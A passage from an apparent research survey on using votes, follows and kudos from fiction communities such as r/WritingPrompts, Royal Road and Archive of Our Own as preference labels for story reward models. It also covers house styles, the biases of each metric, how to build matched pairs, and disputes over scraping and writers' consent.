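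The forum's own tags would allow a more direct comparison of prompt types. *STORYTELLER* (2025), a project on planning plots with language models, lists several. "WP" marks an ordinary prompt, "EU" (established universe) invites fan fiction, and "IP" (image prompt) links to a picture. Fans of a fictional world may vote for accurate references that mean nothing to other readers. With image prompts, a text-only dataset leaves out the picture, so a model can't judge how well a story fits it. Comparing vote scores by tag would be a simple first study, but *STORYTELLER* only describes the tags.

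### How closely a story follows its prompt

The forum's rules, as Fan and colleagues recorded them, allowed loose interpretations of a prompt. Whether readers reward or punish them is mostly unknown.

In the other published LitBench example, the prompt is "Make me cry in two sentences." In the winning reply, a grieving man thinks he will see the woman he lost only if he never wakes up. In the losing reply, the narrator's first love returns after many years. The winner is more obviously meant to make someone cry and has a sharper turn between its two sentences. Either could have helped it win, but a single pair can't show which mattered.

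Results from StoryER suggest that readers' choices don't depend mainly on fit to the prompt, at least when one story has many upvotes and the other has few. Chen and colleagues' model picked the higher-voted story in 74% of test pairs without seeing the prompt. But a story usually reveals its premise, so the model may have been able to infer part of what the prompt asked for.

To measure the effect of fit, researchers could ask readers who haven't seen the votes to rate how closely each reply follows its prompt, then compare replies to the same prompt. The results should depend on the type of prompt. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* used a language model to sort prompts into constrained, implied and open-ended ones. A reply that breaks a 50-word limit has failed at the task, while a reply that overturns an open-ended premise may be the one readers remember. If both effects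 are real, an average over all prompts could show no relationship between fit and votes even though fit matters a great deal.

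## House styles of horror, science-fiction and serial-fiction communities

The tastes described so far are those of r/WritingPrompts. Other fiction communities have their own rules and favorite plots, and readers there mostly vote among stories that already follow them. A high score therefore means that a story did well among similar stories in that community. The communities differ so much that a feature that wins votes in one can break the rules of another.

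### r/nosleep: horror that readers treat as true

r/nosleep is a Reddit horror forum with over 17 million members, according to CrimeReads' *Everything is true here, even if it’s not*. The title is the forum's motto, and readers comment as if the events really happened. The Daily Dot describes suspension of disbelief and interaction with readers as its two main tenets.

The posting rules protect this pretense. *The creepiest place on the internet*, a blog post by the publisher Allison & Busby, lists the main ones. Stories must be in the first person and believable within reason, with no gore or comedic horror, and the narrator can't turn out to be a rabbit or to have been dead all along. Writers have some leeway. Higgypop's *how to write a nosleep story* suggests presenting another person's story as a found diary, as long as the opening is in the first person, and calls the believability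 rules "a very grey area".

Readers of r/WritingPrompts often reward jokes and unexpected twists, and first-person narration had the largest negative weight in LitBench's analysis of winning stories. A writer who followed those preferences on r/nosleep could break several of that subreddit's rules, which apply before readers vote.

The rules also limit what a model can learn from the votes. If every story on a forum is in the first person, first-person narration can't explain why one story in a pair won. A model trained only on these pairs would have no evidence about third-person horror, so its scores for such stories would be guesswork.

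Comments are also less useful. Chen and colleagues drew StoryER's ten aspects of a story, such as the ending and the characters, from recurring topics in r/WritingPrompts comments. On r/nosleep, commenters treat the narrator as a real person in danger, so they can't easily say that the ending is weak.

Stories on r/nosleep and r/HFY are separate posts rather than replies to a shared prompt, so researchers have no ready-made pairs and would have to match stories by date, subject or length. Votes cast without opening the post, which were common in Glenski and colleagues' click logs, are also a bigger concern for these two communities than for replies on r/WritingPrompts.

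### r/HFY: humans as the impressive species

HFY stands for "Humanity, Fuck Yeah!" Science fiction often makes humans weaker or less wise than the aliens they meet, but r/HFY specializes in stories where humans are stronger or wiser. *a little slice of awesome* (2016), a post on a writers' blog, describes many stories in which humans crush evil aliens, along with some clever variations on the theme. The blogger found some of the writing unpolished but enjoyed the stories, including a few very long ones.

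The theme of r/HFY leaves more room for variation than r/nosleep's first-person rule. One story might follow a clever human engineer, and another might show humanity conquering a galaxy. If readers prefer the second, a model could learn that bigger human victories make better stories. That rule might predict votes on r/HFY fairly well, but it would be poor advice for a novelist whose plot depends on humanity losing.

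Feedback may strengthen a house style by influencing which writers stay. *Home Is Where the Up-Votes Are* (2014) modeled how Reddit users choose which communities to take part in. In the model, each user starts with some inclination toward each community, which grows when the user's comments there get replies. The model predicted people's choices significantly better than simpler models did. If fiction writers behave the same way, those whose stories get attention on r/HFY will keep posting there and the rest will gradually leave. The forum's data would then contain few good stories in styles its readers don't like. The model doesn't cover whether feedback also changes how people write.

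### Royal Road: serials that have to keep growing

Royal Road is a site where authors post fiction for free, usually one chapter at a time. Robin (2025), who posts the work of the fantasy novelist Michael J. Sullivan there, says the site leans toward LitRPG, in which characters live by the rules and statistics of a role-playing game, and progression fantasy, in which they steadily become more powerful. Sullivan has sold more than 2.5 million books, yet Robin calls him an extremely "small fish" on the site. His fans may already own the books, but popularity in bookstores doesn't guarantee popularity on Royal Road.

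Readers can follow a story, mark it as a favorite, give it up to five stars, and write comments and reviews. The site's most valuable publicity is the Rising Stars list, which ranks the 50 fastest-growing stories. The top seven also appear on the front page, which can bring them thousands of views in a day.

Royal Road doesn't publish the formula for the list. According to the unofficial *Guide to Publishing on RoyalRoad for Beginners*, the formula counts new views, comments, followers, favorites, ratings and reviews, and compares this growth with the story's own earlier growth and with that of other stories. Even a new half-star rating helps, so a place on the list shows that a story is getting a lot of reactions, not that readers like it.

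Writers adapt to this system in several ways that the guide describes:

- **Release schedule.** Every new chapter briefly puts a story on the front page's list of latest updates. Five chapters of 1,000 words, posted on five days, get more visibility than one chapter of 5,000. Rising Stars also holds back stories under 20,000 words, so some writers publish that much on the first day and at least a chapter a day afterward. They then have less chance to use readers' feedback, which is supposed to be the purpose of the site.
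- **Chapter length.** The site doesn't save a reader's place within a chapter, which favors chapters that people can finish in one sitting. LitRPG readers expect 1,000 to 2,000 words.
- **Hooks.** The guide recommends ending each chapter with something to discuss, guess at or look forward to. It advises against using a cliffhanger every time, because the effect wears off.
- **Exchanges.** Authors recommend each other's stories. Most want nothing in return, according to the guide, which still suggests offering to return the favor. Some authors also trade reviews, although the guide says Rising Stars doesn't count these. Offering a rating or review in exchange for a recommendation is a gray area, since the site may treat it as ratings manipulation. Authors may ask for ratings, but not specifically for five stars.

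These habits make the numbers hard to compare. If two 20,000-word serials each have 500 readers who finish them, the one with twenty chapters gets 10,000 views and the one with four chapters gets 2,000.

Growth-based ranking can also hide a story that its readers like. In *Rant*, a forum user on Scribble Hub, a rival site, complains that Royal Road stops showing stories once they stop growing, even if they have more than 4.5 stars and a few thousand followers. This is one person's complaint, but it matches the guide's description of the formula.

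*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* includes about 136,000 texts from Royal Road, with 12 million follows in total. Readers follow a serial to hear about the next chapter, so they have little reason to follow a complete short story. A model trained on follower counts would therefore learn what makes readers want more of a story. The counts also depend on how long the story spent on the Rising Stars list. The average rating may not represent the audience, because, according to the guide, most satisfied readers stay silent while a small group of unhappy ones is loud.

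A better measure would divide votes by readers. *Modeling Story Expectations* (2024) does this for a platform where people publish books chapter by chapter, using the read and vote counts for each book's first nine chapters. This corrects for exposure, but the audience changes as the book goes on. Suppose 1,000 people read chapter one and 100 vote for it, while 200 reach chapter nine and 60 vote for that. The share of readers who vote has risen from 10% to 30%, but perhaps only because the people who disliked the book have left. It's safer to compare the first chapters of two books than the first and ninth chapters of one.

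### Testing an r/WritingPrompts model on other fiction

If votes reflect how good a story is by a forum's own standards, a model trained on one forum's votes should do worse elsewhere. Chen and colleagues tested this in 2022 with StoryER's model, which they had trained to rank stories using only votes from r/WritingPrompts. That model is much older and weaker than current ones.

The first test used r/shortscarystories, another Reddit horror forum. Eight paid readers rated each story from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared their average ratings with the model's scores. The rank correlation was 0.578, almost the same as the 0.583 for stories from r/WritingPrompts. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the model and the readers put the stories in the same order.) The model ranked horror as the most relevant aspect for 36.5% of the scary stories, compared with 0.5% of those from r/WritingPrompts.

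This is evidence that some preferences carry over, but the test was easy. Half of the 200 stories had many votes and half had few, and the researchers kept those on which the paid readers disagreed least. That left out the middling and divisive stories, which are the hardest to rank. A measure of how unpredictable a story's wording is to a general language model, which used no votes, had a correlation of 0.409 on the scary stories, compared with 0.181 on the r/WritingPrompts ones. The two forums are also similar, since both publish short, self-contained stories for Reddit users.

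Their second test produced the low scores for books and fairy tales described earlier. These averages, on a scale from 0 to 1, add the scary stories and children's books:

| Source | Average score |
|---|---|
| r/shortscarystories, high-voted | 0.743 |
| r/WritingPrompts, high-voted | 0.692 |
| r/shortscarystories, low-voted | 0.355 |
| r/WritingPrompts, low-voted | 0.347 |
| Children's books | 0.318 |
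| BookCorpus, a large collection of books | 0.285 |
| Short fairy tales | 0.233 |

Chen and colleagues' explanation is that readers judge each style of writing differently. This fits the idea of house styles, but the test can't distinguish it from several other explanations.

One possible explanation is that the scores aren't comparable across sources. The model learned only from pairs of stories written for the same prompt, so its training didn't determine how a fairy tale should score against a reply to a prompt. Chen and colleagues warn that comparing unrelated stories gives unpredictable results. The model might give every fairy tale a low score and still rank the fairy tales sensibly. Chen and colleagues would have needed readers' ratings of the fairy tales to check this, and they didn't collect any.

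Length may also have mattered. The training stories had 200 to 800 words, while Chen and colleagues describe the children's books and BookCorpus texts as long. But the fairy tales were short and scored lowest, so excessive length can't explain the whole pattern.

Format is at least as likely a cause. An excerpt from the middle of a book has no proper ending, and StoryER's paid reviewers discussed endings more than any other aspect. The commonly used copy of BookCorpus is also entirely in lower case, with spaces before punctuation. Chen and colleagues don't describe restoring normal formatting, and a model trained only on ordinary Reddit posts could easily give such text a low score because of its formatting.

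A simple test would be to remove the endings from some high-voted r/WritingPrompts stories, convert others to lower case, and score them again. If the average fell from 0.69 to around 0.3, the low scores for books would be weak evidence about literary taste.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) has the data for a much better test, since it covers both r/WritingPrompts and Royal Road. But it treats them as separate prediction tasks, so its results don't show how well a model trained on one would judge the other. Its analysis of academic papers does suggest that changing the audience matters even within one field. The features that predicted citations, which reflect the choices of a whole research community, agreed only weakly with those that predicted prizes (a rank correlation of 0.47).

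### What a model would learn from pooled votes

Combining several communities would give a model more data and a wider range of fiction, but pairing stories across sites by their raw numbers would be a poor way to do it. A Royal Road serial with 3,000 followers would be labeled better than an r/WritingPrompts story with 60 upvotes, even though following and upvoting are different actions, taken by different readers for different reasons. The model could also get many of these pairs right just by recognizing LitRPG, a genre common on Royal Road, without learning to judge the writing.

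Pairing stories only within a community prevents this, and any pooled dataset should do at least that. But it doesn't resolve disagreements between communities about what makes a story good. Suppose Royal Road readers prefer an open ending to a closed one in 80% of pairs, and r/WritingPrompts readers do so in 30%. In an equal mixture, the open ending wins 55% of the time, so a model given only the type of ending would learn to choose the open one everywhere. If the model were also given the community, it could choose the closed ending for r/WritingPrompts and raise its overall accuracy from 55% to 75%.

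The simplest way to provide this information is to put the community's name before the text. In *ComPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) tried this on questions and answers from 187 subreddits. They used the later-winner rule, required the chosen answer to have at least twice as many upvotes as the rejected one, and trained reward models with and without the subreddit's name.

| Subject | Accuracy without name | Accuracy with name |
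|---|---|---|
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% |
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% |

The gains are small. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the community's name is redundant in some cases, probably because the text already reveals where it came from. The same could happen with fiction, since a page of character statistics points to Royal Road and a solemn first-person horror story could well be from r/nosleep. But the history forums, which differ in their rules as well as their subjects, had one of the larger gains. r/AskHistorians expects detailed answers with sources, while r/History does not. Fiction forums with strict rules may resemble the history forums more than the science forums.

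Community names had a larger effect when Kumar and colleagues trained language models to write answers. Human judges preferred the answers of models given the right name, and automatic measures also scored those answers higher. Giving the models a random wrong name made their answers significantly worse. A developer would therefore have to decide which community's taste to use before scoring a story, and a general request for "good fiction" doesn't clearly indicate one.

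Another option is to train a separate model for each community. *ValueScope* (2024) did this for comments on several subreddits. Each model started from one already trained on 133 million Reddit examples, so it only had to learn the local differences from a small forum's votes. *ValueScope* also excluded edited comments and those posted more than a day after the original post, which reduces two problems with vote data from r/WritingPrompts.

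Training a separate model for each community keeps one community's taste from overriding another's, but each model needs enough data. Kumar and colleagues had 706,981 training pairs for gender and sexuality but only 28,645 for history, and a small horror forum might provide far fewer. Dividing the data further by kind of story may not help. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* fitted separate criteria models to different kinds of r/WritingPrompts stories, and these models accounted for no more of the votes than a single model did.

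Most projects should probably start with one model trained on pairs of stories from the same community, with the community's name included in the input. Researchers should report accuracy for each community separately, because good results on a large forum can hide failures on a small one. They can also score the same pairs under different community names. If changing "r/nosleep" to "Royal Road" never changes which story wins, the model either does not use the name or did not detect a difference in taste between the communities. It would then be worth trying a separate model for each community that has enough votes to train one.

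## Kudos, hits and bookmarks on Archive of Our Own

Reddit shows how many votes a story received but not how many people opened it. Archive of Our Own (AO3), a nonprofit site for fan fiction, publishes figures for both. Fan fiction is new stories by fans about characters and worlds from existing books, films and shows. AO3 (2026) reported 10 million registered users and 17 million fanworks. The site doesn't recommend works to users (AO3, 2025), so it has nothing like the secret formula behind Royal Road's Rising Stars list.

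### What each number counts

The kudos button lets readers show they liked a work without writing a comment. AO3 introduced it on December 15, 2010 (AO3, 2011). AO3 lets each registered user or guest leave kudos only once on a work, so a reader who loves every chapter of a long serial still adds just one. Slow connections and double presses sometimes created duplicates, which AO3 deleted in March 2020. Totals that researchers copied before then may be slightly too high.

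Under each work, AO3 names the registered users who left kudos and gives a total for guests. In *An initial look at kudos on AO3 D:BH fics*, dru-r extracted 3,144,226 kudos from these lists for one fandom (the fans of a particular source and their works), 204 fewer than the totals AO3 displayed.

Hits are harder to interpret. *Archive of Our Own & Hits*, an article on the fan-culture wiki Fanlore, quotes AO3's definition of hits as "the number of times your work has been accessed", but the counter ignores many visits. Under a rule AO3 introduced in April 2020 (AO3, 2020), a visit adds a hit only if the visitor isn't logged in as one of the work's creators and no one has visited the work from the same IP address (internet connection) in the last 24 hours. A reader who finishes fifteen chapters in an evening therefore adds one hit, but would add fifteen by reading one chapter a week.

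The old rule counted a hit when someone opened the first chapter or the whole work on one page, unless their IP address matched the previous visitor's. A subscriber who followed an email link straight to chapter nine didn't add a hit. A serial's hits from 2018 and 2022 therefore don't measure quite the same thing.

For several weeks before the change, AO3 couldn't count guests' hits because of emergency measures to cope with heavy traffic. Suppose 400 logged-in users and 600 guests read a story during those weeks, and 10% of each group left kudos. The story would show 100 kudos on 400 hits, or 25%, although only 10% of its readers had left kudos.

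A bookmark saves a work to a user's own list, with optional notes, tags and a "rec" label for recommendations. Private bookmarks are visible only to the user who made them, so researchers can study only public ones. People bookmark works they love, but also works they intend to read later or may need again. A guide to HTML on AO3 has more bookmarks (7,763) than kudos (6,723), and one user's note on it reads "a must bookmark for everyone". In *Comments in Tags*, Gyhagen studied public bookmarks on long works and found that some users write commentary in the tags.

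Comments take more effort, and one enthusiastic reader can leave several. More than 40% of fanworks had no comments in November 2014, according to toastystats (2014), in *[Fandom stats] Kudos, comments, hits, bookmarks, and word count*. Readers can also subscribe to hear about new chapters. A statistics page shows creators how many subscribers they have, according to AO3's announcement of the feature, but readers have little reason to subscribe to a finished one-chapter story.

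### No way to vote against a story

AO3 has no downvote, so a reader who hated a story has the same effect on its kudos as someone who never opened it. This favors stories that divide their readers. Suppose 1,000 people read each of two stories. The first delights 300 of them, who all leave kudos, and annoys the other 700. The second mildly pleases everybody, but only 200 leave kudos. The divisive story gets more kudos, 300 to 200. On Reddit, if the same 300 people upvoted it and half of the other 700 downvoted it, its score would be about −50.

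StoryER's method of pairing popular stories with unpopular ones would also be unreliable here, because zero kudos could mean that readers disliked a story, that nobody found it, or that its fandom is very small.

Hits supply part of the missing information. If a story has 1,000 hits and 100 kudos, at least 900 hits came without kudos. Some were from people who disliked the story, but others were from people who closed the page after a paragraph, enjoyed the story without leaving kudos, or had already left kudos and came back to reread it.

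Some kudos come from bots. Fanlore's *Kudos Bot* describes a flood of guest kudos in October 2021. One writer reported that two stories had each gained more than 300 kudos in 24 hours, and some works ended up with more kudos than hits. Counting only the kudos of registered users would remove this problem, but it would exclude kudos from every genuine guest.

### Why serials have low ratios

Dividing kudos by hits seems to correct for exposure, but hits count visits and kudos count people. The two are related as follows:

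$$\frac{\text{kudos}}{\text{hits}} = \frac{\text{share of readers who left kudos}}{\text{average counted visits per reader}}$$

A one-chapter story with 1,000 hits and 100 kudos has a kudos-to-hits ratio of 10%, while a serial with 10,000 hits and 300 kudos has a ratio of only 3%. If each person opened the one-chapter story once, 10% of its readers left kudos. But if each of the serial's readers opened it on ten different days, it had only 1,000 readers, and 30% of them left kudos.

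If everyone read the serial in a single evening, it had 10,000 readers and 3% of them left kudos. If its readers averaged more than 3.3 counted visits each, a larger share of them left kudos than of the one-chapter story's readers. AO3 doesn't publish that average, so the totals don't show which story readers liked more. Rereading also lowers the ratio of kudos to hits, though by less, so a story that people return to every winter will have a lower ratio than an equally popular one that they read once.

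Works with more chapters tend to get fewer kudos per hit. Jing, DeDeo and colleagues (2019) found a correlation of −0.52 between chapter count and kudos per hit in *Sameness Entices, but Novelty Enchants in Fanfiction Online*. They downloaded their data in March 2016, when visits through direct links to later chapters didn't add hits. The site now counts those visits, so the relationship could well be stronger.

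### Other influences on the counts

Fan-fiction readers usually look for particular characters, and often for a particular couple, so a story about a famous pairing can attract a large audience before anyone knows whether it's good. One single-chapter story on AO3, set during an episode of a television series, has 20,230 kudos on 136,814 hits. Another, about private letters that end up in a used bookstore, has 402 kudos on 3,000 hits. The television story has fifty times as many kudos mostly because it has more hits. The ratios of kudos to hits are close, at 14.8% and 13.4%.

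Tags and ratings influence who opens a work. Jing and colleagues found that stories with elements such as violence or character death did worse. A reader who avoids a story because a favorite character dies in it isn't judging the quality of the writing.

Older stories have had more time to collect kudos, but newer ones may reach a larger audience in their first week than older ones did, because AO3 keeps growing. Audiences can also change quickly. AO3 reported that between February and April 2020, traffic rose by 24%, kudos by 23% and comments by 42%, so different counts can change by different amounts over the same period.

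Serials also have an advantage in raw counts, because each new chapter gives people another chance to find them. Readers can sort works by kudos, which makes stories that are already popular easier to find. In the music experiment by Salganik and colleagues, displaying download counts more prominently increased the lead of the most popular songs, and sorting by kudos could have the same effect on stories.

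An author's following is harder to measure. Jing and colleagues used the number of works an author had written and found no significant effect, but that number is a poor substitute for the number of fans. *Analyzing Network Effects on a Fanfiction Community* (Carvallo and Parra, 2019) examined a sample of users on FanFiction.net, an older fan-fiction site. In that sample, 37 users had named an author with 107 stories as a favorite, and 28 had named an author with only 5.

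Carvallo and Parra sampled 83,600 user profiles and tried to predict which of 8,877 authors had been named as a favorite by more than one user. A model that used profile information, such as the number of stories written, had a pseudo-R² of 0.12, on a scale where 0 means that the information adds nothing. Adding each author's position in the network of favorites raised it to 0.34. That gain probably overstates the importance of position, because the researchers used the same links to build the network and to define popularity, so an author whom many people name as a favorite is almost certain to look well connected. The researchers didn't analyze the text of the stories.

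### Do readers prefer the familiar?

Jing and colleagues used the text of stories to study whether readers preferred those that resembled what their fandom had recently published. They collected 671,908 works by 124,305 authors in 23 fandoms, including Marvel and Sherlock Holmes, and analyzed English-language works of more than 500 words.

To measure this, they used a topic model, an algorithm that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and describes each story as a mixture of those groups. They then compared each story's mixture, $f$, with the average mixture, $c$, of works from the same fandom in the previous six months. With $v$ as the midpoint between the two, the novelty score is

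$$s = \frac{1}{2} D(f \,\|\, v) + \frac{1}{2} D(c \,\|\, v), \qquad D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

In a simplified case with only two topics, suppose the average work in a fandom is 90% romance and 10% combat. A story that is 80% romance and 20% combat gets a novelty score of 0.01, while one that is 10% romance and 90% combat gets 0.37.

A high novelty score doesn't imply quality. One work in the top 0.1% of the Marvel fandom consists of the sentence "I am Groot" repeated 437 times. The measure also ignores word order, so it can't detect an unusual plot made from ordinary elements.

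Works with higher novelty scores had fewer hits, kudos, comments and bookmarks. An increase of 0.1 in the score was associated with about 11.8% fewer kudos, after the researchers adjusted for fandom, chapters, ratings, warnings and whether the work featured one of the fandom's five most common relationships. But more novel works had more kudos per hit. When the researchers allowed for curved relationships, kudos per hit peaked at moderate novelty, while the raw counts were highest for familiar works and rose again slightly for extremely novel ones.

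Jing and colleagues conclude that familiarity attracts readers and novelty increases their enjoyment. Their evidence for the first claim is stronger. Novel works also tended to have fewer chapters, which raises kudos per hit for the reason given above. When the number of chapters is held constant, using their published correlations, the correlation between novelty and kudos per hit falls from 0.33 to about 0.22. Their own regression also left a small positive effect of novelty, but novel works didn't have more kudos per hit under a second measure of novelty, based on individual words.

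The people who open an unusual story are also not typical readers, because they have usually seen its tags and summary and decided they want that kind of story. If 50 fans of a rare pairing open a story and 15 leave kudos, its ratio is 30%, but readers chosen at random might like it much less. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't establish causes.

These figures are from the 2023 version of the preprint. The study has since appeared in *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*, as Ars Technica's *Fanfic study challenges leading cultural evolution theory* (2025) reported.

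### Three possible labels

If the pattern holds, a reward model trained on raw kudos would tend to favor familiar stories, while one trained on kudos per hit might favor moderately novel ones. The works mentioned earlier show how much the possible training labels can differ.

| Work | Kudos | Kudos per hit | Bookmarks per kudos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television story, 1 chapter | 20,230 | 14.8% | 17.8% |
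| Letters story, 1 chapter | 402 | 13.4% | 15.2% |
| HTML guide, 15 chapters | 6,723 | 1.6% | 115.5% |

Raw kudos counts are the simplest label and the least affected by accidental rereading or a change in AO3's hit counter. But without careful matching, they mostly measure audience size, so a model could predict them well by learning which characters are popular.

Kudos per hit works better for one-chapter stories, especially if both stories in a pair date from after the April 2020 change. The ratio becomes unreliable when a story has few hits. A story with 4 kudos on 20 hits has a ratio of 20%, twice that of the story with 100 on 1,000. The cautious estimate that Reddit uses for its "best" order would give them similar scores, 8.1% and 8.3%. This estimate treats hits as a sample of independent readers, which is only an approximation, but it prevents a handful of friends from deciding a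 label.

Bookmarks per kudos is the weakest of the three. People can bookmark a work without leaving kudos, or before they have read it, so the ratio doesn't reliably show how many of the people who liked a story wanted to keep it. It also falls when more people leave kudos without bookmarking, so a story can score worse because more readers liked it. Public bookmarks with the "rec" label would be a clearer sign of approval, though many works may have too few to compare.

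### Building matched pairs

StoryER and LitBench use votes from Reddit, and StoryReward's reader data come from Douban, so their results don't show how well kudos would work. A researcher who wanted to find out could build pairs as follows:

1. Keep finished, one-chapter stories in one language, posted after April 2020, and leave out any with signs of fake kudos.
2. Match stories by fandom, main pairing, rating and major warnings.
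3. Require both stories to be from the same month and similar in length, for example within 20% of each other.
4. Collect both sets of counts on the same day, at least a year after posting, and require a minimum number of hits.
5. Label a story "chosen" only if it has clearly more kudos and clearly more kudos per hit.

Suppose three stories meet the first four conditions. Story A has 240 kudos on 2,000 hits (12%), story B has 126 on 1,800 (7%), and story C has 420 on 6,000 (7%). The researcher would keep the pair A and B, because A has more kudos and a higher ratio of kudos to hits. The researcher would discard A and C, because C has more kudos but a lower ratio. B and C would also be discarded, because their ratios are equal and C has more kudos only because more people opened it.

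The last condition makes the labels more reliable but discards some of the most interesting cases, such as an unusual story that few people opened but most of those who did loved. Researchers could keep those pairs in a separate test set and ask new readers to read both stories in full and compare them. The results would show whether raw kudos or kudos per hit better predicts what people enjoy when they haven't chosen the story.

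A story's kudos may partly reflect the size of its author's following, which needs a separate check. Comparing two stories by the same author would keep the following roughly constant, especially if they appeared in the same month. Archive of Our Own also lists the registered users who left kudos on a story, whereas Reddit's votes are anonymous. A researcher could therefore exclude kudos from people who had already left kudos on the author's earlier work, then compare stories using the rest. Tracking named people's reading habits would raise privacy concerns, in addition to the consent questions that copying stories for AI training already raises.

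AO3 has released data that researchers could use to estimate how many close matches exist. According to AO3's description, the files give each work's creation date, language, word count, completion status and tags, but not its kudos or hits, or a title to look them up by. Close matches will be much easier to find in large fandoms, so a dataset without limits per fandom could consist largely of stories about Marvel characters.

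The pairs would still lack the shared prompt that r/WritingPrompts provides. Xia and colleagues had a language model write a shared prompt for each of StoryReward's pairs, but on AO3 a researcher could give the reward model each author's summary and tags. Readers normally see these before they open a story, so the model would get roughly the same advance information as the people whose kudos it was learning to predict. It might still misjudge stories that depend on knowledge of the original book or show.

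Kudos also come from a different audience than Reddit's votes. Jing and colleagues describe fan-fiction writers and readers as skewed toward young women and English-speaking countries, whereas Reddit's users skew male. If a reward model trained on matched AO3 pairs also predicted votes on r/WritingPrompts, it would be less likely to have learned preferences specific to one of these groups.

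## Scraping, consent and access to community fiction

To build those AO3 pairs, a researcher would need the text and counts of thousands of stories, and AO3's own data release contains neither. Researchers can get community fiction in several ways without asking the writers. They usually scrape it, using a program that opens public pages and saves their contents. On Reddit, they can also request posts and scores through the site's API, an interface for programs. Or they can use a copy that someone else has made, as Fein and colleagues did for LitBench's training stories.

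### AO3 stories in web crawls

*AI and Data Scraping on the Archive* is a May 2023 statement by the Organization for Transformative Works (OTW), the nonprofit that runs AO3. It confirms that AO3 data was in Common Crawl, a free collection of web pages that developers use to train language models. In December 2022, OTW added code to ask Common Crawl not to scrape the site again, but it couldn't remove stories from existing datasets.

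It is unclear how many stories Common Crawl took. A fan writer in Gizmodo estimated that millions had been used to train AI. Futurism's *Writers Furious When Fanfiction Site Won’t Ban AI-Generated Work* reports that fans had noticed that Sudowrite, an AI writing assistant, could write "omegaverse" stories, a type of erotic fan fiction. This suggests that the underlying model was trained on fan fiction, but the stories could have come from other sites.

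OTW limits how fast anyone can load pages and makes no exceptions for researchers. It has no policy against responsible data collection, including by academics, and says that blocking all scraping would also block legitimate uses such as search engines. A researcher can therefore copy public stories from AO3, but only slowly. At one page every five seconds, a single computer would need about two years to open 12.6 million works.

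### The 2025 upload to Hugging Face

In April 2025, fan writers learned that someone had copied stories in bulk from Archive of Our Own (AO3). *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)* describes how the uploader, nyuuzyou, went through work numbers 1 to 63.2 million and collected the publicly accessible ones. Each entry contains a story's full text, title, author's username, fandom, characters, tags, warnings, publication date and word count. In the announcement *Archive of Our Own (AO3) Dataset*, nyuuzyou called it the most expensive dataset they had made so far.

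The listed fields don't include kudos, hits or bookmarks, so the upload couldn't supply preference pairs on its own. Researchers would have to return to AO3 for the counts, which would be newer than the text.

Fanlore's *Theft of Fanworks Perpetrated by nyuuzyou* reports that PaperDemon, one of seven sites that nyuuzyou had scraped, broke the news on April 15. By April 23, all the datasets were unavailable on Hugging Face, at least temporarily, because of takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that lets copyright owners ask a website to remove copies of their work. By then nyuuzyou had also uploaded the data to ModelScope, a Chinese platform, and to a personal website in Russia. The ModelScope copy disappeared within hours, but the one on the personal website remained.

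The uploader filed a counter-notice disputing the takedown and had heard nothing after a week, which was too soon to expect a result. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, a website must restore the material 10 to 14 business days after a valid counter-notice, unless the person who requested the takedown reports having gone to court. But nyuuzyou's page still showed the dataset as disabled in November 2025, more than six months later. Hugging Face may have considered the counter-notice invalid, the other side may have sued, or there may be another explanation.

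### Old copies during the 2026 outage

AO3 went offline on October 29, 2026, after a security incident, and returned on November 15. OTW said in a status notice, quoted in Bleeding Cool's *Archive of Our Own Is Back Online And It's (Almost) Fully Functional*, that no works, bookmarks or kudos were lost. OTW couldn't rule out a leak of its user database. Most features worked again, but readers could temporarily download stories only as HTML files.

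During the outage, a site called ao3.life offered AO3 stories as free e-books and sold AI-narrated audiobooks. It claimed to have more than 15 million works, according to IBTimes UK's *AO3 Returns After 17-Day Security Shutdown* (2026). Its operator, who described himself as a 17-year-old in India, said AI agents had searched the web for archives, datasets and shared links. He said he had reused earlier collections and hadn't taken the stories directly from AO3 during the outage, according to Clubic's *Il vend leurs histoires en livres audio générés par IA*.

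Nobody seems to have checked his account independently. If it is accurate, a shop offered copies for sale that people had made for research or safekeeping. Researchers who publish the full text of stories will probably lose control of how others use it.

Writers who wanted their work removed from ao3.life had to prove authorship by leaving a note on their AO3 profile. Khosla notes in *AO3 has been down for weeks* that this was impossible while AO3 was down. The operator said he had sold about 11 audiobooks and handled more than 2,000 removal requests in a day before he closed the site on November 2.

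Readers also shared their saved copies in Google Drive folders, which some writers also objected to. One writer, identified as Avery in Infobae's *Con AO3 caído, lectores copian historias de fanfiction a Google Drive* (2026), found her stories on two copycat sites and got them removed, but she didn't know whether she had found every copy.

### How writers have responded

The most common defense seems to be locking a story so that only registered users can read it. According to Fanlore, many writers locked their stories after the 2025 upload and advised others to do the same. OTW recommends locking as some protection against large-scale scraping, but warns that it won't stop every scraper. Locking also can't protect a story that someone has already copied.

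In May 2023, some writers threatened to remove their stories. They were angry that OTW allowed AI-generated fan fiction and that Betsy Rosenblatt, who chaired its legal committee, had told an interviewer she was excited that "AIs are reading fan fiction now". OTW deleted the interview excerpt and apologized, Futurism reported. It is unclear how many writers removed their stories.

Organized protests were small. A protest collection on AO3 had 26 works by July 2023, according to Fanlore's *AO3 & AI Generated Content*, and Potter's April 2025 petition, *Make AO3 Hire Coders to Prevent AI Scraping of Stories*, had 57 signatures in a stored copy. But these numbers are a poor measure of how many writers object, since locking a story takes less effort than organizing a campaign and protects the story.

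The most frequent objection is the lack of consent. OTW told the US Copyright Office that users should be able to opt out of AI training. One commenter on OTW's statement said that only an opt-in system would be fair, because many writers don't know about the scraping and some have died. Others objected to companies profiting from work writers gave away. Another commenter feared that commercial AI would weaken the legal defense of fan fiction and expose fans to lawsuits.

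In a post that Fanlore reproduces, a writer called RaraeAves argues that AO3 exists mainly for writers to store their work, and that a story with no kudos has the same standing there as a popular one. A dataset that uses kudos to label the less popular story "rejected" treats the stories as competitors, which their writers may never have intended.

### The argument for research use

Defenders of the 2025 upload relied on fair use, the US doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, a law review article, makes a broader case for AI training under this doctrine. It criticizes the Copyright Office's theory that a model's output can harm the market for human work just by being in the same genre. The Office itself called this theory "uncharted territory".

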